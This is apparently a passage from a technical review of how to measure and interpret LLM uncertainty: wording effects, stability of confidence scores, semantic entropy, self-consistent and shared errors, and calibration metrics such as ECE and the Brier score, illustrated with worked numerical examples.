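Suppose the user can afford 100 samples and wants the average rate over all reasonable wordings. With K wordings and n samples of each, the variance of the estimated average is

V = σ_w²/K + σ_s²/(K × n).

Here σ_w² is the variance between wordings, which is 0.024 in the example, and σ_s² is the average variance of a single answer to a given wording, about 0.142 when the answer is coded 1 if it is 1911 and 0 otherwise. Since K × n is always 100, the last term stays at about 0.0014 however the user divides the samples, and only more wordings can reduce the other term.

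| Wordings | Samples of each | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |

Sampling each wording once gives the best estimate of the average, but we then can't separate the effect of wording from chance, because each wording has only one answer, which either is or isn't 1911. Separating them takes at least two samples per wording. With variances like these, a rough calculation suggests that about 20 wordings with five samples each would give the best estimate of the wording effect.

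Wordings also take more work than samples, since someone has to write them and check that they mean the same thing. The formula is valid only if the wordings are a random draw from those that users would type. Five paraphrases from one person may be more alike than a random draw would be, and the estimate of wording's effect would then be too low.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) used real questions and divided a budget of 12 GPT-3.5 answers per question among one to six paraphrases. They measured how much the answers varied by converting each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and adding up the variances. As in the library calculation, this total is the variance between wordings plus the variance within them. They then tested how well the total separated right answers from wrong ones.

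On trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.835 with one wording to 0.874 with four, then slipped to 0.864 with six. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, it rose from 0.692 with one wording to 0.720 with six. Six answers to six different wordings did slightly better than 12 answers to one wording on both sets, at half the cost. (Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination.)

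Raising the temperature also spreads out the answers and improved AUROC in the same study, but unlike paraphrasing, it made the answers less accurate.

Adding wordings helped some models more than others. On trivia questions, going from one wording to six raised the AUROC of Llama 2's chat version from 0.792 to 0.836, but raised the base version's only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues conclude that further training for chat makes a model more sensitive to wording. They also report that wording accounted for a larger share of the variance in the chat version, but this is weaker evidence. Their formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the share one half for any question on which all the answers agree. With many samples per wording, one half is more than the share expected when wording has no effect, so a model that gives the same answer more often can look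 more sensitive than it is. These models are several generations old, and the size of the gains may not carry over to newer ones.

### Movement in scores taken from a single answer

Most methods other than counting can produce a score from one answer. Xia and colleagues tested ten of them on GPT-4o and ten open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of four sets of short factual questions (SciQ, PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions).

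Three of the ten methods use the token probabilities of the answer. The others are P(True), stated confidence, a separate text classifier trained to predict correctness, and four methods that read the model's internal activity. GPT-4o's internals are not public, so only five of the methods could run on it.

The study has three measures, and its terms are narrower than "stability" as used for the library. *Robustness* is about prompts. Xia and colleagues kept each question fixed, set the temperature to 0, and varied the instruction in ten ways, such as "Answer the question" and "Provide an answer for the question". For each question, they took the standard deviation of the scores across the prompts whose answers meant the same as the default prompt's answer. With N questions,

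robustness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ SD(scores across prompts with equivalent answers).

*Stability* is about the form of the answer. The researchers kept the prompt fixed, sampled ten answers at temperature 0.7, and had GPT-4o group them by meaning. They used the same formula, but took the standard deviation over the largest group of equivalent answers.

*Sensitivity* is about changes in meaning. Let Δ(A, B) be the average absolute difference between a score from group A and a score from group B. Then

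sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ |Δ(largest, smallest) − Δ(largest, largest)|,

where "largest" and "smallest" are the groups with the most and fewest answers to a question. Suppose the largest group for the library question contains "1911" with a score of 0.9 and "It opened in 1911" with 0.8, and the smallest contains only "1912" with 0.4. The average difference between the groups is 0.45. Within the largest group it is 0.05, counting each answer's difference from itself as zero. The question's sensitivity is therefore 0.40.

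In the simulation described earlier, the predictor that used only question difficulty had a stability of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.00, although its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83.

Another simulated predictor gave each answer a random score of 0 or 1, with a higher chance of 1 on easier questions. Its stability was only 0.72, and its sensitivity was 0.18 even though it ignored the answers. The formula takes absolute values, so random differences between groups count as sensitivity. A sensitivity figure therefore means little unless stability is also high.

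Results for seven of the methods on PopQA, averaged over models, show how differently the measures can come out.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Token probability, rescaled on training questions | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
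| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Separate text classifier | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Probe on the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe on the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Stated confidence was among the most stable scores but had the worst calibration of the ten methods. Both can be true because a model that outputs 0.95 for nearly everything will output 0.95 again when someone changes the instruction.

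Robustness depends partly on how spread out the scores are. In the token probability rows, rescaling the scores into a narrower range raised robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowered sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04, while AUROC stayed at 0.84. The rescaled score distinguished right from wrong answers no better than the original, so the extra robustness did not help a user who wants to rank answers.

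Across all models, methods and datasets, the new measures were only weakly related to the old ones. Xia and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. ECE and the Brier score had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, but the correlations between the new measures and ECE, Brier score or AUROC all fell between −0.33 and 0.26. Two of the new measures, stability and sensitivity, had a correlation of −0.80, so methods that responded more to a change of meaning also tended to respond more to a change of phrasing. Larger models did slightly better overall, though the pattern varied by method and model family.

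### What the averages leave out

High average robustness can hide large jumps in individual scores. An average standard deviation of 0.01 could mean that every claim's score moves by about 0.01, or that 98% of the scores never move and the other 2% flip between 0 and 1. Xia and colleagues give examples of such flips. Under all ten instructions, a Qwen model named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs, but its P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. A large Mistral model's stated confidence did the same on a question about a chemical element.

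Robustness also excludes cases where the answer changes. On PopQA, an average of only 6.4 of the ten prompts, including the default, produced an answer equivalent to the default prompt's, and the study measured robustness on those alone. The robustness of 0.98 therefore means that stated confidence rarely changed when the answer stayed the same. A user who rewords an instruction on such questions has a good chance of getting a different answer, perhaps with the same high confidence.

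Sensitivity has a different limitation, because it measures how far a score moves but not whether it moves in the right direction. One of the study's examples asks which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, and the correct answer is concave. A Llama model got the scores backwards, stating a confidence of 0.00 in both "Concave" and "Concave lens" and 1.00 in "Convex". Its stability and sensitivity on that question were still both a perfect 1.00.

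Different answers don't always deserve different scores. If the library opened in 1911, the answers 1925 and 1926 might both deserve a score close to zero. Xia and colleagues partly address this by comparing pairs of answer groups that were both right or both wrong with pairs in which only one was right. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.231 for the matching pairs and 0.347 for the mixed ones, so it responded more when the answers differed in correctness. The models' stated confidence was, on average, hardly more sensitive for the mixed pairs (0.089) than for the matching ones (0.084).

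The study covered only short factual questions in English. It reworded the instructions but never the questions, so it did not directly test changes like the library user's five wordings. GPT-4o judged both correctness and equivalence. Its correctness labels matched 94.6% of those on which two human annotators agreed, which suggests that judging errors are a smaller problem than the narrow range of rewordings.

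The study omitted scores based on agreement among samples because its three measures already require several outputs. One could still compute robustness by drawing a fresh batch of samples for each prompt, as the library user did, but this would take many times as much computation. Stability would automatically be 1.00, because counting gives the same score to all answers with the same meaning.

### Rewording the request for confidence

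Xia and colleagues measured how much stated confidence changed when they separately reworded the instruction for the answer and the request for confidence. The average standard deviation was 0.014 when they reworded the answer instruction and 0.087, about six times as large, when they reworded the confidence request. The corresponding average robustness scores were 0.986 and 0.913.

The seven requests for confidence differed more than the instructions did. Some changed the scale from 0–1 to percentages or 0–10, and some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". Two asked the model to choose a phrase, such as "Likely" or "Almost Certain", which the researchers converted to a number. This conversion caused part of the movement, because "Almost Certain" became 0.95 and a model that would have written 1.00 could not reach it by choosing a phrase. Changing the scale or a single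 word generally caused less disagreement than switching to phrases. Models of up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones.

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) ran a smaller check on two more capable models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 100 factual questions under two prompts. One asked it to rate its confidence in the answer, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with web search switched on.

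These high correlations don't show that the models gave the same numbers, because correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores. If the first prompt produced 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on three questions and the second produced 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the correlation would be 1. A user who accepted only answers scored above 0.75 would accept two answers under the first prompt and none under the second.

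A question's two scores can differ even when the two sets of scores have the same mean and a correlation of 0.85. If both sets have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between a question's two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.08.

This matters because Kale uses the check to support results such as the rise in GPT-5's ECE from 0.10 to 0.17 when web search became available in the main experiment. If changing the prompt shifted every score by 0.07, ECE could change by the same amount without affecting the correlation. Kale does not report the average difference between the two prompts' scores, which would have been more informative.

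### Reordering and changing the evidence

Users often supply evidence with a question, and reordering that evidence should not change the probabilities if the content stays the same. Dixon tested this on simulated cases with three possible states, whose correct probabilities were known exactly from the rules that generated the data. Two small OpenAI models were given the evidence. For each state, software added up the probabilities of the phrases that stood for it, and a correction fitted on other cases converted these totals into final probabilities.

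Dixon tested rewording on 24 cases, running each twice, and set in advance how far the probabilities could move and still count as equivalent. After a paraphrase that preserved the information, they stayed within that margin in 93.8% of runs for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence before the definitions of the states lowered this to 70.8% and 81.3%. This may be because models process text from left to right, so they process evidence that comes first without the definitions, but the experiment can't confirm this.

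Repeating the same prompt would have shown almost none of this. In a separate test on 100 cases with five repeats each, variation between repeats made up only 1.8% and 0.7% of the total squared error. The software read probabilities directly instead of counting sampled answers, so there was little random variation to average out, and more repeats would barely have reduced the error.

Dixon also proves a limit on how much a rewording can move the probabilities of the counted answers after software rescales them to add up to 1. Let d be the total variation distance between the model's outputs under the two wordings, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Let m be the total probability of the counted answers before rescaling, under whichever wording makes it smaller. The rescaled probabilities can then move by at most 2d/m in total variation distance.

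When m is small, a small change in the model's probabilities can cause a large change in P(True). Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.09 and "False" 0.01, with the remaining 0.90 on other words. P(True) is 0.09/0.10 = 0.90. If a new wording changes the two probabilities to 0.05 each, P(True) drops to 0.50. Only 0.04 of the model's probability has moved, but the score has fallen by 0.40. The limit on the change in this case is 2 × 0.04/0.10 = 0.80. Software that reports only the rescaled score hides the warning sign that 90% of the model's probability was on other words.

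Dixon tested whether the final probabilities were stable only because they didn't depend on the evidence. With full evidence in the main test, the error relative to the correct probabilities was about 0.04. Removing some of the evidence raised it by 0.173 for one model and 0.200 for the other. On 12 cases per model, Dixon also replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory value, and the probabilities moved in the right direction in 95.8% of runs for one model and 100% for the other. Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence moved them only slightly on average. The samples are small, but because the correct probabilities are known, the test shows whether each probability moved in the right direction, which Xia and colleagues' sensitivity measure does not.

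## When agreement across samples indicates truth

Agreement across samples suggests that an answer is right when wrong answers would vary from sample to sample, but not when the model would tend to repeat the same wrong answer. For example, if 80 of 100 samples give 1911 as the year a library opened, the natural explanation is that the model learned the date, because a model with no information about the library would probably name many different years.

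### How much agreement should raise a probability

Suppose a model has learned the right opening year for half of all small-town libraries, and gives that year in 90% of samples. For the other half it has learned nothing, and each sample is a random pick from 20 years. If five samples about one library all give the same year, that year is almost certainly right. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, but such agreement happens about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if the model learned the right year, and once in 160,000 times ((1/20)⁴) if it picks at random.

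Now suppose the model has learned the right year for 50% of libraries, nothing for 40%, and a wrong year for the remaining 10%, which it also gives in 90% of samples. Five matching answers are as likely from a wrong year as from a right one. Random picks contribute almost nothing, so the probability that the year is right is

(0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.59) ≈ 0.83.

A hundred matching samples would leave the probability at 0.83. The first few rule out random picking, and later ones don't help distinguish between the two remaining cases.

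Agreement among five human witnesses can be stronger evidence than agreement among five samples from one model. If each witness had consulted a separate source with an independent 10% chance of error, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. Samples from one model don't influence each other, but they share the same weights and come from the same distribution, so a wrong year learned in training affects all of them.

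### The consistency hypothesis

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) turns the assumption behind agreement scores into three testable statements, each that one average similarity, μ_C, is greater than another, μ_I.

- Sim-Correct: correct answers are more similar to other correct answers than incorrect answers are to correct ones.
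- Sim-Separate: correct answers resemble one another more than incorrect answers resemble one another.
- Sim-Any: correct answers are more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than incorrect answers are.

Only Sim-Any leads directly to a confidence score, because a user can compute an answer's average similarity to the other sampled answers without an answer key.

The tests covered eight datasets and three tasks: answering questions (CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions), summarizing news (CNN/DailyMail and XSum), and translating questions into SQL, a language for querying databases (Spider, Spider-Realistic and BIRD). Models from 2023 and 2024 produced 30 outputs per item at six temperatures. Xiao and colleagues mostly measured similarity with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct words that two outputs share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

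On average, all three statements held on all eight datasets, and Sim-Correct showed the largest differences. The pattern was weaker for summaries, probably because good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. On two of the three SQL datasets, it was also weaker for a model fine-tuned on the task than for one given only a few examples. Xiao and colleagues suggest that wrong queries vary less after fine-tuning, the condition that weakens the inference in the library calculation.

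The hypothesis is much less dependable for a single question. On Natural Questions, the researchers had to pool about five questions at a time before 60% of the pools showed a statistically significant Sim-Any difference. Even that 60% may be too high, because the test treats every pair of answers as a separate observation although each answer appears in 29 pairs.

The grading may also explain part of the result for questions and summaries. An output counted as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference text, and two outputs that resemble the reference will tend to resemble each other. The SQL results avoid this problem because a query counted as correct only if running it returned the right data.

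Agreement is still often one of the better signals of correctness. On Spider, a score based on average similarity had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for average token probability and 0.54 for P(True). Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, found that agreement among GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.663 for stated confidence. The gap was smaller on Natural Questions, at 0.693 to 0.641.

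### Semantic entropy

Word overlap is a crude measure of agreement. "1911" and "It opened in 1911" agree but have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.25, while "It opened in 1911" and "It opened in 1912" contradict each other but have a similarity of 0.60. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group if a natural language inference model judges that each implies the other.

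Suppose that four of ten samples read "1911", three read "It opened in 1911", and the other three read "The year was 1911", "1912" and "1913". Treating every wording as a different answer gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of 2.05 bits. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.92 bits, so more than half of the original entropy came from differences in phrasing.

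If all ten samples gave the wrong year, 1913, the semantic entropy would be zero, just as it would be if all ten gave the right year. Semantic entropy can therefore only detect errors that vary between samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Too Consistent to Detect* that the method's developers acknowledged this limit.

### Errors that repeat

Newer models can repeat wrong answers very consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a university course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini had lower average agreement than the largest model (82% against 89%), but its majority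 answers were right slightly more often (52% against 48%).

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and again found more agreement among the larger model's answers, but this time the two models were equally accurate. A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models used ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at that level of agreement was 20%. Ding suspects that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would inflate all these error rates. Some such problem is likely, because Opus 4.7's overall accuracy of 58% is low for a recent model.

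Some of the agreement came from the options' positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orderings on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. A user who sampled one ordering 50 times would have seen strong agreement and no sign that it depended partly on position.

Reasoning before answering can make wrong answers coincide more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, switching their reasoning mode on and off while the weights stayed the same. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times per mode. Althoubi measured how often wrong answers matched with a collision index. If n answers to a problem are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a,

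C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

C is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from those given to a problem, are the same. If the five wrong answers are 1912 three times, 1913 once and 1914 once, C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.30. If all five were 1912, C would be 1.

Reasoning raised the average collision index in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on competition mathematics and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA Diamond. The models fail on different problems with and without reasoning, which could have distorted the comparison, so Althoubi repeated it using only problems that a model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without. The index still rose in all nine combinations with enough problems left to compare.

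If a model gets a question right in half its samples, two samples are both right with probability 1/4 and give the same wrong answer with probability C/4, where C is the probability that two wrong answers match. Two matching answers are therefore right with probability 1/(1 + C). Raising C from 0.379 to 0.509 lowers this probability from 0.73 to 0.66.

But reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on competition mathematics a majority vote removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not models reasoned. Weighting the votes by confidence was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark. The gain that Zhang and colleagues found from weighted votes on GPT-4.1 nano may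 therefore be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

Tan and colleagues studied the extreme case in slightly older open models. They called an error self-consistent if the model's temperature-0 answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the samples differed in meaning.

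Much of that gap arises because the errors were selected by their agreement, so the results for methods that don't use agreement are more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.76 on varying errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones, while a probe on the model's activations had 0.92 and 0.79. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so checking agreement detects a smaller share of larger models' errors.

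### When disagreement doesn't mean error

An answer can also be right when samples disagree. In Althoubi's tests, when fewer than half the samples were right, the most common answer was still right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models.

Lucky guesses also produce unstable but correct answers. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it did not have the answer, it had the answer to about 18% of the questions, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No score computed from a model's own output can reliably separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

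Questions with several legitimate answers cause a different problem, because a spread of answers may be correct. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prepared two sets of such questions, with 468 and 2,553 items. One asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. The researchers estimated how the answers should be distributed by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each fact, which gave 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen.

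If p* is this reference distribution and p is the model's distribution over answers, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The entropy H(p*) of the reference distribution p* measures how many ways there are to answer correctly. Tomov and colleagues measure the model's epistemic uncertainty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p* ‖ p), which measures how far the model's distribution p is from p*.

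When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero, and the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. Widely spread answers then indicate a problem, because no answer, including the right one, can have a high probability. When there are several right answers, widely spread answers need not indicate a problem. A model that gave heat, fuel and oxygen in the reference proportions would have a divergence of zero and almost the highest entropy possible for three answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the model's answer distribution can distinguish such a case from real ignorance, since the same distribution could match one reference and be far from another.

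Across six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 at ranking TriviaQA questions by the divergence, where 0.5 again means chance. TriviaQA questions have one answer. On the two ambiguous sets, semantic entropy scored only 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67.

These results measure how closely the model matches Wikipedia's proportions, not whether its answers are true. A model that answered heat 90% of the time, and fuel and oxygen 5% each, would always be right. Its divergence would still be 0.89 with natural logarithms, the same as for a model that gave the only right answer to another question 41% of the time. If a user needs only one component of the fire triangle, strong agreement on heat is harmless. The greater risk is that the user rejects "oxygen" because it appears in only 29% of samples.

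Reading the sampled answers can help explain why they disagree, which counting them cannot do. Nan and colleagues give the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when Robert Borden held the office until July and Arthur Meighen took over. In another of their examples, ten answers about the energy changes in a flashlight split five to five because some overlooked that a battery stores chemical energy. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit in either case, but resolving the first disagreement requires a more precise date in the question, while resolving the second requires the fact that some answers missed.

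Nan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-mini read ten answers to each uncertain question and label the cause of the uncertainty as ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. They then clarified the questions and sampled again. Uncertainty fell sharply for questions labeled ambiguous and mostly persisted for those labeled as missing knowledge. The answers came from two old models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a user can apply the same test to any model by clarifying the question and seeing whether the answers converge.

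### Errors that models share

Models often make the same mistakes, which limits the advantage of checking an answer with a second model instead of another sample from the first. On GPQA, Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance would have produced a match on about 31% of the questions, given how often each model chose each option. The pattern was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 10 matches out of 14. Claude Opus 4.7 had 6 matches out of 12, which could be chance.

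*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency across many more models and finds it stronger among accurate ones. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had disclosed a connection between them.

Flawed questions account for some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark that all 37 tested models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and in some cases the mistake was in the test.

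Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This is compatible with the other results, which cover only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues' figure also includes questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, so matches are more common.

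Agreement from a second model is stronger evidence when the two models share fewer errors. In the library calculation, agreement within one model could raise the probability that a year was correct to only 0.83. Suppose a second model gives the same year for 80% of the libraries where the first learned the right one. Its agreement then raises the probability to about 0.98 if it repeats 9.6% of the first model's learned errors, but only to 0.89 if it repeats half of them.

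### What an outside source adds

*Position* likens current uncertainty methods to clustering and points out that most of them measure whether a model's outputs agree with each other, not whether they match the facts. The town's records can help check the facts. Suppose an annual report from the time gives 1911. If 1911 is right, such a report might say so 95% of the time. If the model had learned 1911 by mistake, an independently compiled report might contain the same error 1% of the time. The report would then raise the odds that 1911 is right from 5:1 to 475:1, a probability of about 0.998. Without the report, one more sample that gives 1911 would leave the odds at 5:1, because the model produces that answer equally often whether 1911 is right or wrong.

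The benefit of checking a model's answer against an outside source depends on that source being independent of what the model learned from. If a web page copied a wrong year from the same place the model learned it, the page would agree with the model for the same reason another sample would. A good record can also provide the right year when none of the samples contain it.

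## Calibration measured over many claims

Calibration requires P(y = 1 | s) = s at every level of the score s. A single outcome can refute a score only if that score is exactly 0 or 1. The town's records can show whether the library opened in 1911, but not whether 0.80 was the right score, because a fifth of claims with a calibrated score of 0.80 are false.

One outcome gives slight evidence about whether a score of 0.80 is calibrated. Suppose the alternative is that only 60% of claims with this score are true. A true claim then favors 0.80 over 0.60 by 4 to 3, and a false one favors 0.60 by 2 to 1. Ten independent claims, eight of them true, favor 0.80 by only 2.5 to 1, but a hundred with 80 true favor it by more than 9,000 to 1.

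Suppose a larger trivia check contains 1,000 claims scored 0.80, and 790 of them are true. The standard error of the share of true claims is

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013.

The share is 0.01 below the score, which is less than one standard error, so the result is compatible with perfect calibration at this level. It is hard to reconcile with a true rate of 0.75, which would produce 790 or more true claims in only about one check in 500. This calculation assumes the claims are independent. If all 1,000 came from 50 articles and errors clustered by article, the uncertainty would be larger.

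### Building a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram groups claims with known answers by their scores, commonly into ten bins of equal width from 0 to 1. It plots one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that are true on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

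Suppose the trivia check has 2,000 claims in all, and their scores fall into five of the ten bins.

| Bin | Claims | Mean score | Share true | Gap | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.19 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.30–0.39 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.50–0.59 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 680 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

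ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of claims:

ECE = (20 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.08 + 200 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.01 + 680 × 0.05) / 2,000 = 0.029.

The largest gap is in the smallest bin, but it is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The best evidence of miscalibration is in the top bin, where the gap is half as large but more than four standard errors. A diagram that omits the number of claims in each bin would draw attention to the smallest bin instead. The ECE of 0.029 also does not show that the low scores are too low and the highest scores are too high.

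### Small bins and sampling error

If 80% of claims in a bin are true, the standard error of the observed share is 0.13 with 10 claims, 0.04 with 100 and 0.02 with 400. With 10 claims, at least six will be true 97% of the time. If the rate were 60%, at least six would still be true 63% of the time, so it is hard to tell good calibration from severe overconfidence with only 10 claims in a bin.

Sampling error also pushes ECE upwards. A bin's observed share almost never equals its mean score. ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. With claims spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated procedure would have an average ECE of about 0.07 on 200 claims and about 0.02 on 2,000.

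The ECE also depends on the number of bins. Suppose 100 claims have a score of 0.75 and 85 are true, while another 100 have a score of 0.85 and 75 are true. With separate bins, the ECE is 0.10. With one bin for both groups, the mean score and the share true are both 0.80, so the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins can make calibrated scores look miscalibrated. If every claim had its own bin, calibrated scores of 0.80 would give an ECE of about 0.32, because the gap would be 0.20 for each true claim and 0.80 for each false one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

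### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. For the 1,000 claims scored 0.80, each true claim contributes (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one contributes 0.80² = 0.64. The average is (790 × 0.04 + 210 × 0.64) / 1,000 = 0.1660.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split this number into three parts. Group the claims by score, and let group k have n_k claims, score s_k and share true o_k. Let o be the share true among all N claims. Then

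Brier = Σ(n_k/N)(s_k − o_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how much the groups differ in their share of true claims. It lowers the Brier score because scores that separate likely claims from unlikely ones are useful. The last term, base uncertainty, depends only on the overall share of true claims, so no choice of scores can change it.

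The 1,000 claims form a single group, so they have no resolution:

0.0001 − 0 + 0.1659 = 0.1660.

Almost all of the Brier score comes from the base uncertainty. The scores are very well calibrated, but they don't help find the 210 false claims.

Suppose another procedure gave 0.94 to half of the same claims and 0.64 to the other half, and 94% of the first half and 64% of the second were true. It would also be calibrated, but its resolution would be 0.15² = 0.0225, which would lower the Brier score to 0.1434. Its AUROC would be about 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the procedure that gave every claim 0.80.

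A predictor that gave every claim the base rate of 0.79 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1659 on these claims. Like the scores of the simulated predictor that gave every answer 0.5, its scores would be calibrated but would not distinguish true claims from false ones.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) compares two sets of test results. In one, higher confidence scores clearly go with more correct answers. In the other, the scores have no meaningful relation to correctness, yet the expected calibration error (ECE) is lower. When a model gives nearly every answer a score close to 1, ECE mostly reflects how often the model is right, so an accurate model can appear well calibrated even if its scores don't show which answers are wrong.

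A model can also be overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave each one a probability of success and then tried to find a proof or a counterexample. The researchers dropped 13 conjectures, mostly because they had already been solved or were faultily stated. The model resolved 9 of the other 87, or 10.3%, compared with its average stated probability of 61.7%.

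| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 0.50 every time. Applying Murphy's formula to the averages in the table gives roughly

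0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350.

Most of the loss is miscalibration. A forecast of 0.103 for every conjecture would have had a Brier score of only 0.093, but it would have been useless for choosing which problems to attempt. The model's probabilities were of some use for that, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least 0.75, compared with 5 of the other 70.

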